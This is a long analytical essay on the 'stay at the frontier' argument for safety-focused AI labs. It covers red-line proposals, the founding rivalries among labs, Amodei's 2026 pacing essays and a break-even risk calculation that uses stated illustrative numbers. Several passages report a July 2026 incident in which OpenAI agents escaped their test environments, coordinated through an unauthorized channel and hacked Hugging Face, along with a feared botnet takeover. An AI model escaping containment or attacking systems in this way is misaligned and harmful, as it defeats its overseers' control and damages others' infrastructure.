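# The argument that safety-conscious AI labs must stay at the frontier

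## The argument and the limits it bears on

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the people who run several of them have warned that these systems could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either because someone misuses them or because they act against their makers' intent. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies have continued to build these systems. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the AI race, opens with that statement. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the strongest systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material.

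Several developers say they build advanced AI systems because somebody will build them anyway, and it had better be somebody careful. This is the stay-at-the-frontier argument, which holds that careful developers should keep advancing the technology so that less careful ones do not lead. The frontier here means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few companies able to build them.

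In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) concede that the company is in a "peculiar position", since it develops a technology it believes may be among the most dangerous in human history. They see no contradiction in this and call it "a calculated bet on our part". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they argue, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the lead to developers who give safety less attention. They later describe the bet as a choice between taking part and abstaining, and add that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic is therefore defending a way of behaving within the race rather than the race itself, and it counts competition among the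 circumstances that keep it from acting as an ideal developer would.

### The five steps

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. Developers differ in how safely they would build it.
3. Whoever leads has the most effect on the outcome.
4. A careful lab can lead, or stay close to the lead, without adding more danger than it removes.
5. So a careful lab should stay at the frontier.

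Deciding which company is the "careful lab" and which is the "careless rival" takes judgement, and a company that describes itself as safety-focused has made that judgement itself.

Anthropic's sentence states steps 1 and 2 and the conclusion. Askell and colleagues add a few lines later that leading matters because commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. The word "better" implies that a careful lab removes more danger than it adds, but the passage offers no separate argument for that claim.

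Some of these steps are factual claims that evidence could in principle settle. One is that powerful AI is coming regardless of who builds it, although this concerns a future nobody can yet observe. The constitution hedges this claim with an "if". Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* says without hedging that if one company holds back, others will build the technology "nearly as fast". The argument needs something close to this stronger version, the counterfactual premise that others would build the same systems at about the same time if the careful lab stopped. If rivals would instead get there three years later, powerful AI would still be coming regardless of who built it, but the careful lab's work would have taken away three years that everyone else could have used to prepare.

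The claim that developers differ in how safely they build is also factual, and probably the least disputed of the five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across the whole range of mental tasks) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written before he became a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, explains why the differences matter. Where safety work competes with capability work for resources, developers who skimp on safety may advance faster. The others can respond by cutting back too, perhaps releasing systems that fail their own standards but are safer than what they expect from competitors. If they don't, the least cautious developers may end up with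 the most powerful systems. Carlsmith adds that responsible developers may also attract more money and talent, which could offset this. How safe each company is relative to the others remains a matter of judgement, and every company will judge in its own favour.

The claim that the leader has the most effect on the outcome is framed as factual, but it combines two different ideas of leading. In Tan's model, the first developer to reach artificial general intelligence takes nearly everything, and the runner-up's payoff is roughly zero. Askell and colleagues mean the influence a successful company has over research, policy and the habits of its industry. A careful lab can have that influence from second or third place, but if the winner takes everything, staying close is worth little and the lab has to win. The two ideas therefore require very different amounts of speed, and a company that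 shifts from one to the other can justify a good deal of acceleration without noticing that its argument has changed.

The argument depends most on step 4, which is mainly a judgement about how the danger a lab adds compares with the danger it removes. The lab adds danger because its own systems may fail or fall into the wrong hands, and its progress may speed up its competitors. It removes danger by keeping a careless rival out of the lead or by making others more careful. There are facts on both sides but no common unit for comparing them, and the lab making the judgement has an interest in the result. Frazier's (2026) *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, a broadly sympathetic review of Amodei's policy views, still advises readers to keep some scepticism because Anthropic's soaring valuation may colour its chief executive's analysis. An interested party can still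 be right, but outsiders have reason to ask for the calculation behind the "calculated bet", and they have little to check because no odds have been published.

The conclusion that a careful lab should stay at the frontier is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other four steps alone. It also needs the moral premise that a developer ought to do whatever minimizes total risk, even if that means building the technology it fears. Someone who believes that no company may expose people to a risk of this size without their consent could accept every factual claim in the list and still reject the conclusion.

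### Red lines

The stay-at-the-frontier argument gives a careful lab a reason to keep developing frontier AI by weighing one danger against another. Red lines rule out such weighing, because they are proposed limits on AI behaviour, development or use that no one may cross whatever the benefit.

Scientists from China and the West drew up one influential set in Beijing in March 2024, at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that the Safe AI Forum hosted on that occasion with the Beijing Academy of AI. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part. Their agreed text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains five lines:

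- An AI system should be able to copy or improve itself only if people expressly approve the step and help to carry it out. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts as improvement.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
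- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The scientists wanted governments to enforce these lines on everyone. They proposed that states register large models and training runs, that access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, and that developers be required to show their systems will not cross the lines. They also asked developers and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

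Crossing at least one of the lines is no longer a remote possibility. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI has detailed how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Whether the incident crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm it did.

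The broader campaign began at the United Nations in September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now has more than 300 prominent signatories, including fifteen winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. It defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances" and leaves the exact list to scientists and diplomats. Staff at frontier developers also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organization.

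The signatories asked governments to have an international agreement on red lines operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The plan published with the appeal would have reached only the start of treaty negotiations by then, even if every step succeeded. States would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, a UN dialogue in Geneva would produce a fuller set in July, and a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers would invite or open negotiations by December.

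With less than four weeks of the year left, governments have reached no such agreement. The campaign did bring in diplomats from more than twenty countries, and its workshops repeatedly identified the same six areas of danger, including loss of control. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). That month the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation). President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General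 Assembly*). A treaty without the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would bind few of the developers it was written for. The United States and China did make a narrow deal on AI incidents, which is some progress but far short of a list of prohibitions.

The campaign's managers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the policy group The Future Society, have meanwhile backed a single limit. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), by the two groups and AI Safety Connect, urges governments to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign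 Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The deadline would fall in late 2027. The request has also softened. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for independent oversight and common baselines for frontier systems, neither of which has to include an absolute prohibition.

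### Limits on development and limits on use

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sorts its examples into AI behaviours and AI uses. For the stay-at-the-frontier argument, it is more useful to sort them by when they apply, because a developer can respect some of them without slowing down.

| Proposed limit | What it would forbid | Where it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorization | Developing or deploying such systems | Inside the lab |
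| Systems that no one can shut down at once after losing control of them | Developing them | Inside the lab |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that give it | At release |
| Cyberoffensive agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Releasing them without control | At release |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Using AI for either | With the customer |
| Nuclear launch authority | Handing it to an AI system | With the state |

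A limit on how models are used has little effect on a company's ability to compete on capability. A company can refuse to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance and still train the next model on schedule. Anthropic did something like this in early 2026, when it refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The refusal put money and government favour at risk, but did not directly threaten the company's place at the frontier. The argument can still put indirect pressure on limits on use, since revenue pays for the next model and a less scrupulous supplier may take the contract. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees tried to prevent this pressure with an open letter urging their own firms to hold to the same limits.

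Limits on development conflict directly with the argument. If using AI systems to improve other AI systems is the fastest way forward, a careful lab that unilaterally gives this up will fall behind any rival that does not. By the argument's own reasoning, the lab then loses the influence that justified its presence at the frontier. The more seriously a lab takes the danger of a careless rival in the lead, the stronger its reason to go as far as the limits allow, and perhaps to break them.

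Limits on release fall somewhere in between. A developer can comply by keeping a dangerous model in-house and still use it to speed up its own research. The wording of the self-improvement red line also leaves room for such research. The Global Call's version requires only human authorization, so a lab complies if its staff approve each round of automated research, however little they contribute. The IDAIS version is stricter because it also requires human assistance, but nobody has said how much is enough.

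A limit that binds every frontier developer at once would remove much of this pressure, because a lab that stopped would no longer be handing the lead to one that had not. Both the Beijing scientists and the Global Call's signatories asked for such a limit. The developers all stand to lose from a catastrophe, and some of their senior people have signed the Global Call. If every developer fears catastrophe, why isn't that enough to keep them all within the limit?

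Tan argues that, contrary to the usual expectation, the threat of a large disaster does not lead to restraint in a race where all players would suffer the disaster and only the winner collects the prize. A developer would suffer the same harm whether it or its rival deploys the fatal system, so that harm does not affect its choice between moving first and waiting. By contrast, in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint can hold once the harm from an AI that escapes its makers' intent exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since players in the earlier model choose before the race has begun, while those in Tan's are already racing.

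## How the companies have stated the argument

In Tan's model, the developers are already racing when the game begins, but the real companies first had to decide to enter. In several cases, their founders did so because they distrusted someone who had entered earlier.

### Each lab against an earlier one

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the earliest of these companies, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence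 from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own releases. Musk answered that this was probably worth a conversation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. The founders announced OpenAI that December.

Altman's email states the stay-at-the-frontier argument briefly: AI is coming, and some developers are better than others, so a better one should get there first. The argument depends most on how competitors react, but he did not consider how Google might respond to a new competitor staffed by some of the field's best researchers. The founders did plan one safeguard. Emails published by OpenAI show that in November 2015 Altman told Musk the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. This restricted only release, so the lab could still have built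 such a technology without asking the board.

In these emails, the fear of Google is more about power than accidents. Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also worried that Hassabis might create a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and colleagues shared this worry in an email to Musk, one of the court exhibits indexed by Tech Emails. A lab can therefore count as the careless rival because of what its owners might do with a working system, even if its engineers are as careful as anyone's.

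Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with a different complaint. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, explained it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He and his future co-founders had measured how models improved with more data and computation when training one cost a thousand or ten thousand dollars, and they forecast that the trend would hold at costs of up to ten billion. OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the forecast, but the founders doubted that those leaders took seriously how hard the models would be to control, or that states as well as individuals would use them. Amodei called the years since then almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building the same technology. The argument, however, depends on a comparison with what would have happened if Anthropic had never been founded,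 which this experiment does not provide.

Musk had also fallen out with OpenAI. Hagy (2023) recounted in *Fortune* that he had proposed taking control of it to catch up with the tech giants. In July 2023 he launched xAI to compete with both OpenAI and Google. Hagy wrote that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence (an AI smarter than people) that would still serve human interests.

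Hassabis, whose company OpenAI's founders had set out to beat, called for an AI standards body in July 2026 (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on the "precious window before AGI arrives". A standards body could hold Google and its rivals to the same tests, so his proposal does not require Google to be more careful than they are.

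Each of these founders may have judged the earlier lab correctly. But OpenAI began as the trustworthy alternative, and within five years its own researchers were leaving, so a lab's reputation at its founding is a poor guide to how the next founders will see it.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI formalized its reasoning in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

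In the Charter, OpenAI also said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

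This promise follows from the argument. If a lab needs to lead only because someone careless might otherwise do so, it no longer needs to once someone careful is ahead. The promise's weakness was that OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and a company founded on distrust of its competitors will not easily conclude that one of them deserves its help.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if existing trends lasted only another year or two, they would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. If OpenAI accepted Amodei's forecast and regarded Anthropic as careful, the typical trigger would be more or less met, but the two companies have continued to compete.

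It is unclear on paper whether the clause still stands, but in practice it appears not to. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, cited it as part of a corporate structure designed to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the promise to assist a rival. In the nearest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This would allow OpenAI to resume the race after collaborating, whereas the Charter committed it to giving up the race.

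Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and highlighted the newer one's emphasis on society learning to cope with each new level of capability. In June OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. Altman promised in April to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he neither withdrew the clause nor explained its absence, so nobody outside the company should rely on it.

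### Four versions of the argument

The companies have given four reasons for a careful lab to stay at the frontier. These reasons depend on different facts, which is easy to miss because a single statement often contains several of them.

The oldest version of the argument is that a careful lab should lead so that a careless one does not. Altman's 2015 email and Musk's fear of DeepMind both rely on it. More recently, Anthropic's research institute warned in *When AI builds itself* that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Anyone who argues this way has to rank the developers by how careful they are and believe that the order in which they reach advanced AI will matter a great deal.

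Another reason to stay at the frontier is that a lab there may change how its rivals behave. Anthropic, the main proponent of this view, calls this a race to the top. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and shares detailed analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. Its practices also attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to copy those practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

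Amodei says he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that, by building AI carefully and getting others to follow, the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. Step 4 of the argument depends on this claim, and his evidence for it here is his own account of how competitors have reacted. He doesn't say that influence will be enough, and he also wants legislation. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of the idea, credits Anthropic with never claiming that such a race was sufficient.

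A narrower argument is that safety researchers need very capable systems to study, because some safety problems may appear only in them. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It said that safety and capability often have to advance together, though it wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. Askell and colleagues likewise say that Anthropic's commercial success helps pay for research on frontier models. But researchers can need to study a powerful model without needing to build the next one. Outsiders can do part of the work if a developer gives them access, and Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

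The fourth reason, a geopolitical one, is that democracies must lead so that authoritarian states do not. Amodei has argued this at the greatest length. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he put the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, through mass surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. He added that a country that got ahead might become very hard to catch, because each generation of AI can help design the next. In June he said that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

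He does not trust democracies simply because they are democracies. His January list of worrying actors put democratic governments second and also named AI companies, which he thought could in principle use their products to brainwash huge numbers of customers. Musk had a similar fear about Google in 2016. A lead for the United States would therefore not settle who inside the country should hold the power.

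### The argument in 2026

Amodei published four long essays between January and November 2026. Over the course of them, he moved from resisting a substantial slowdown to demanding that the industry slow down, but he continued to reject a halt.

In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was simple and the rewards were enormous. If every company in the democratic world slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could see no way to persuade or compel them to stop. He did think a "slight moderation" was possible. Democracies could delay their adversaries by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use some of that time to build more carefully. A common legal framework would restrain the companies racing within the democracies.

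By June Amodei thought the dangers had become concrete enough for binding rules. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much frontier systems could threaten cybersecurity. Until then Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws. Now he proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models, modeled on aviation safety, and government power to block any that posed unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. He also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and withhold them from adversaries, so the race between countries would continue even as regulation tightened within them.

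Two developments then persuaded Amodei that prevention could not keep up, and in September he wrote, "We must slow the pace". First, AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and he described them as behaving like a fanatically devoted collective. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

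Amodei's accompanying plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would embed outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing unilaterally. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls this pacing, which means slowing how fast capabilities improve without halting development.

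In the same essay, Amodei reverses the case from research access. The need for capable models to study had been a reason to press ahead, but once such models exist, it becomes a reason to slow down and study them. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them before systems reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

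Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf himself agreed that commercial competition worsens the danger, but he did not want the industry to regulate itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Another difficulty is that if a leading company persuades everyone to slow down equally, it would tend to keep its lead. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. He may be right that nothing else would win their agreement, but rivals and regulators have reason to look closely at who benefits from the terms.

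In Part 2, published in November, he writes that Anthropic aims to prove by example that a company can act responsibly, and to let market pressure spread its practices. He rejects the common reading that the race to the top is an attempt to finish safe AI before competitors finish unsafe AI. On his account, Anthropic seeks to influence other companies rather than replace them. This is in tension with the warning in *When AI builds itself* about less cautious developers catching up, and with the bet described in Claude's constitution.

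Amodei also concedes that the strategy contains "a real tension". The leading company has more power to pull others upward, but its lead also accelerates the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in front, though less powerfully. In defence of the strategy, he writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The company has also recently delayed training, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei gave an older example at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure whether it wanted to start a race, and OpenAI then released ChatGPT.

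Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its competitors into both. Whether this is a good trade depends on how high a standard the race to the top sets. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standard woefully inadequate, and notes that Amodei himself admits a company could run the race to the top from second place.

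Despite his concern about speed, Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. The first reason applies the idea of replacement to states, since the aim is again for the more trusted party to arrive before the less trusted one. A verified guarantee that China would also stop would answer only that reason, so even a treaty that everyone obeyed might not win him over. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no test or date, whereas the OpenAI Charter at least suggested odds and a period of two years.

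At the end of November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that their belief in human control was the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the labs to agree on such limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also value competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is in tension with replacement, since one careful lab far ahead of the others would itself be a concentration of power.

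### First place or a place near the front

Each of the four reasons calls for a different position in the race.

| Reason to stay at the frontier | Position it requires | What would permit slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Ahead of any careless rival | A careful rival in the lead, or a limit that also binds careless ones |
| Influence | Near enough to compete for staff and customers | Rivals that would go on copying the lab's practices |
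| Research access | Access to frontier models, not necessarily one's own | Current models that still have much to teach |
| Democratic lead | Democracies ahead of authoritarian states | A national lead large enough to spend |

Suppose a careful American lab falls six months behind a careless American rival. If the lab meant to take the place of careless developers at the frontier, it has failed for as long as the gap lasts, and it has a strong reason to accelerate. If it meant to influence other developers, it has lost some influence but can still recruit, publish and set an example. Its safety researchers still have unsolved problems to work on and models almost as capable as the leader's. The democracies' lead over China hasn't changed.

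The example also shows a gap in the geopolitical case, which can justify chip controls and a fast-moving American industry but not the participation of any one company. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be working in the same country under the same laws. To show that its participation matters, Anthropic would have to argue either that the United States might lose its lead without it or that the remaining companies would use the lead badly. The second is the replacement argument again, and it requires Amodei to rank American developers by how careful they are, which his argument for a coalition of democracies would otherwise let him avoid.

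A lab that cites influence or research access can explain why it trains models close to the best in the world, but it needs a further argument for trying to train the best. In the case of influence, it would have to show that the extra influence from having the best model reduces risk by more than the extra acceleration of AI development increases it. Amodei acknowledges both effects but does not estimate the size of either.

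## When taking part lowers the total risk

Whether a careful lab lowers the total risk by racing depends on what would happen if it stayed out. A short calculation shows what the lab would need to know to tell whether it removes more risk than it adds.

### The break-even condition

Let R0 be the chance of a catastrophe if the careful lab stays out of the race. If it takes part, let p be its chance of leading, Rc the risk when it leads and Rr the risk when a careless rival leads. The lab cannot know in advance who will lead, so the total risk of taking part is an average of Rc and Rr, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

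p × Rc + (1 − p) × Rr

Taking part lowers the risk only if this average is smaller than R0. Rearranging the terms gives the condition:

p × (Rr − Rc) > Rr − R0

The left-hand side is how much the lab lowers the risk by leading in the rival's place, multiplied by its chance of leading. The right-hand side is how much the lab raises the risk by entering and then losing, since the careless rival then leads a more crowded and hurried race. If Rr is larger than Rc, entering lowers the total risk when the lab's chance of leading exceeds (Rr − R0) ÷ (Rr − Rc).

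People who say that somebody else will build the technology anyway often assume, without noticing, that Rr equals R0. The right-hand side is then zero, and any chance of leading justifies taking part. Altman made this assumption in his 2015 email to Musk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives reason to doubt it. In Gan's model, labs compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe, and each lab races harder when there are more of them, provided that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard when they all behave alike. But Gan also finds that restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule, which suggests that R0 may not be far below Rr. The size of the gap depends on how soon rivals would build the same systems without the lab.

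The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show what the answer depends on.

| Case | R0 | Rr | Rc | Chance of leading the lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25% | 30% | 20% | More than 50% |
| Competition makes the careful lab less careful | 25% | 30% | 26% | No chance is high enough |
| The lab's influence makes its rivals safer | 25% | 27% | 20% | More than about 29% |

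In the starting case, the lab's entry adds five percentage points to the risk if a rival leads, but the risk is ten points lower if the lab leads instead. Entering therefore lowers the total risk only if the lab leads more than half the time. If it leads 60% of the time, the total risk is 24%, slightly lower than if it had stayed out. If it leads a third of the time, the total is about 27%, which is worse than staying out. A lab is unlikely to have a better than even chance of leading in a race with three or four evenly matched companies.

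If competition weakens the lab's own standards until Rc reaches 26%, the lab is still safer than its rival, at 30%, but even certain victory would leave the total risk one percentage point higher than if the lab had never entered. To lower the total risk, the lab has to be safer than the race would have been without it. Careful labs often defend themselves by saying they are safer than their competitors, but that is the wrong comparison. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect Rc to rise under competition. It argues that racing takes time and effort away from safety research, so developers are likely to have made less safety progress by the time they reach any given level of capability.

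In the third case, Rc is again 20%, but the lab's rivals follow its example and take more care, so Rr falls to 27%. Taking part then adds only two points of risk if the lab loses, and the risk is seven points lower if it leads than if it loses, so a chance of leading of about 29% is enough. If the lab's influence brought Rr below 25%, taking part would lower the total risk even if the lab never led. This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's claim that a company can run the race to the top from second place. The replacement argument, by contrast, requires the lab to have a chance of leading.

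The condition depends only on the differences between the risks. If all three risks in the starting case were fifty percentage points higher, the lab would still have to lead more than half the time, even though catastrophe would be far more likely than not whatever it did. A lab can meet the condition while building something with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of the same reasoning in governments, where officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

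### Inputs that move together

The lab's chance of leading depends partly on how careful it is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each competitor picks a level of safety, and a lower level raises its chance of winning.

Suppose the careful lab leads only 40% of the time when it holds Rc at 20%. With Rr at 30%, the total risk is 26%, so it should have stayed out. If it cuts some corners, Rc might rise to 22% while its chance of leading rises to 70%. The total risk then falls to 24.4%, so by this calculation the lab should be less careful. But the rivals can cut corners too. If that raises Rr to 32% and brings the lab's chance of leading back down to 40%, the total risk is 28%, higher than the original 26%.

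Being careful may make a lab lose its position in other ways. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that cautious labs adopt new safeguards voluntarily and slow down while reckless ones ignore them, and that investors then favour the faster labs, whose better models also help them improve further. If so, better safety research could lower Rc and still raise the total risk by lowering p. The post lists several ways this argument could be wrong. For instance, business customers may prefer safer suppliers, or a reckless lab may suffer a failure that sets it back. The post offers no measurements, so the direction of the effect is still uncertain.

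If Anthropic's founding sped up the race, closing the company today would not undo the progress its rivals have already made. Deciding whether it should continue therefore requires a higher R0 than deciding in 2020 whether it should start. If R0 has risen from 25% to 29% and the other starting numbers hold, the lab needs to lead only 10% of the time. So a good case for staying in the race does not show that the company was right to enter it.

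### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only catastrophes, leaving out the diseases that advanced AI might cure and the wealth it might create. Someone who values those benefits highly could accept a somewhat higher risk to get them sooner. Carlsmith does not think these benefits justify the present risk. He explained his view in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker to help design Claude's character. He argues that even a purely selfish person would probably do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years while safety research catches up. Most of the benefits would still come, but later.

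The formula also treats every outcome short of catastrophe as equally good, whoever ends up in charge. Musk's fear of Google was about such an outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival countries and includes a separate term for who wins. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 0, a country has no reason to prefer one safe outcome over the other, so its choice depends on risk alone, as the careful lab's does here. If W is 1, losing safely is worth nothing. The higher a developer sets W, the more danger it will accept to avoid coming second, and a developer that says it races for safety's sake may partly be racing for the winner's advantage.

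Nobody knows any of the inputs to within a few points, and the answer is very sensitive to them because it is one small difference divided by another. In the starting case, each of the three risks could be wrong by two points. If R0 is really 23%, Rr 32% and Rc 22%, the lab needs to lead 90% of the time. If they are 27%, 28% and 18%, it needs to lead only 10% of the time. Two people could therefore agree almost exactly about the dangers of AI and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a particular lab should exist.

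R0 is especially hard to picture because it describes a world that never happened. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, and he judges the company's effect to be positive on balance, though with less confidence than he would like. He adds that the thought experiment has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Some might be making other companies more careful, or working for governments and non-profits, which would make R0 lower than it seems if one imagines the company and its people gone.

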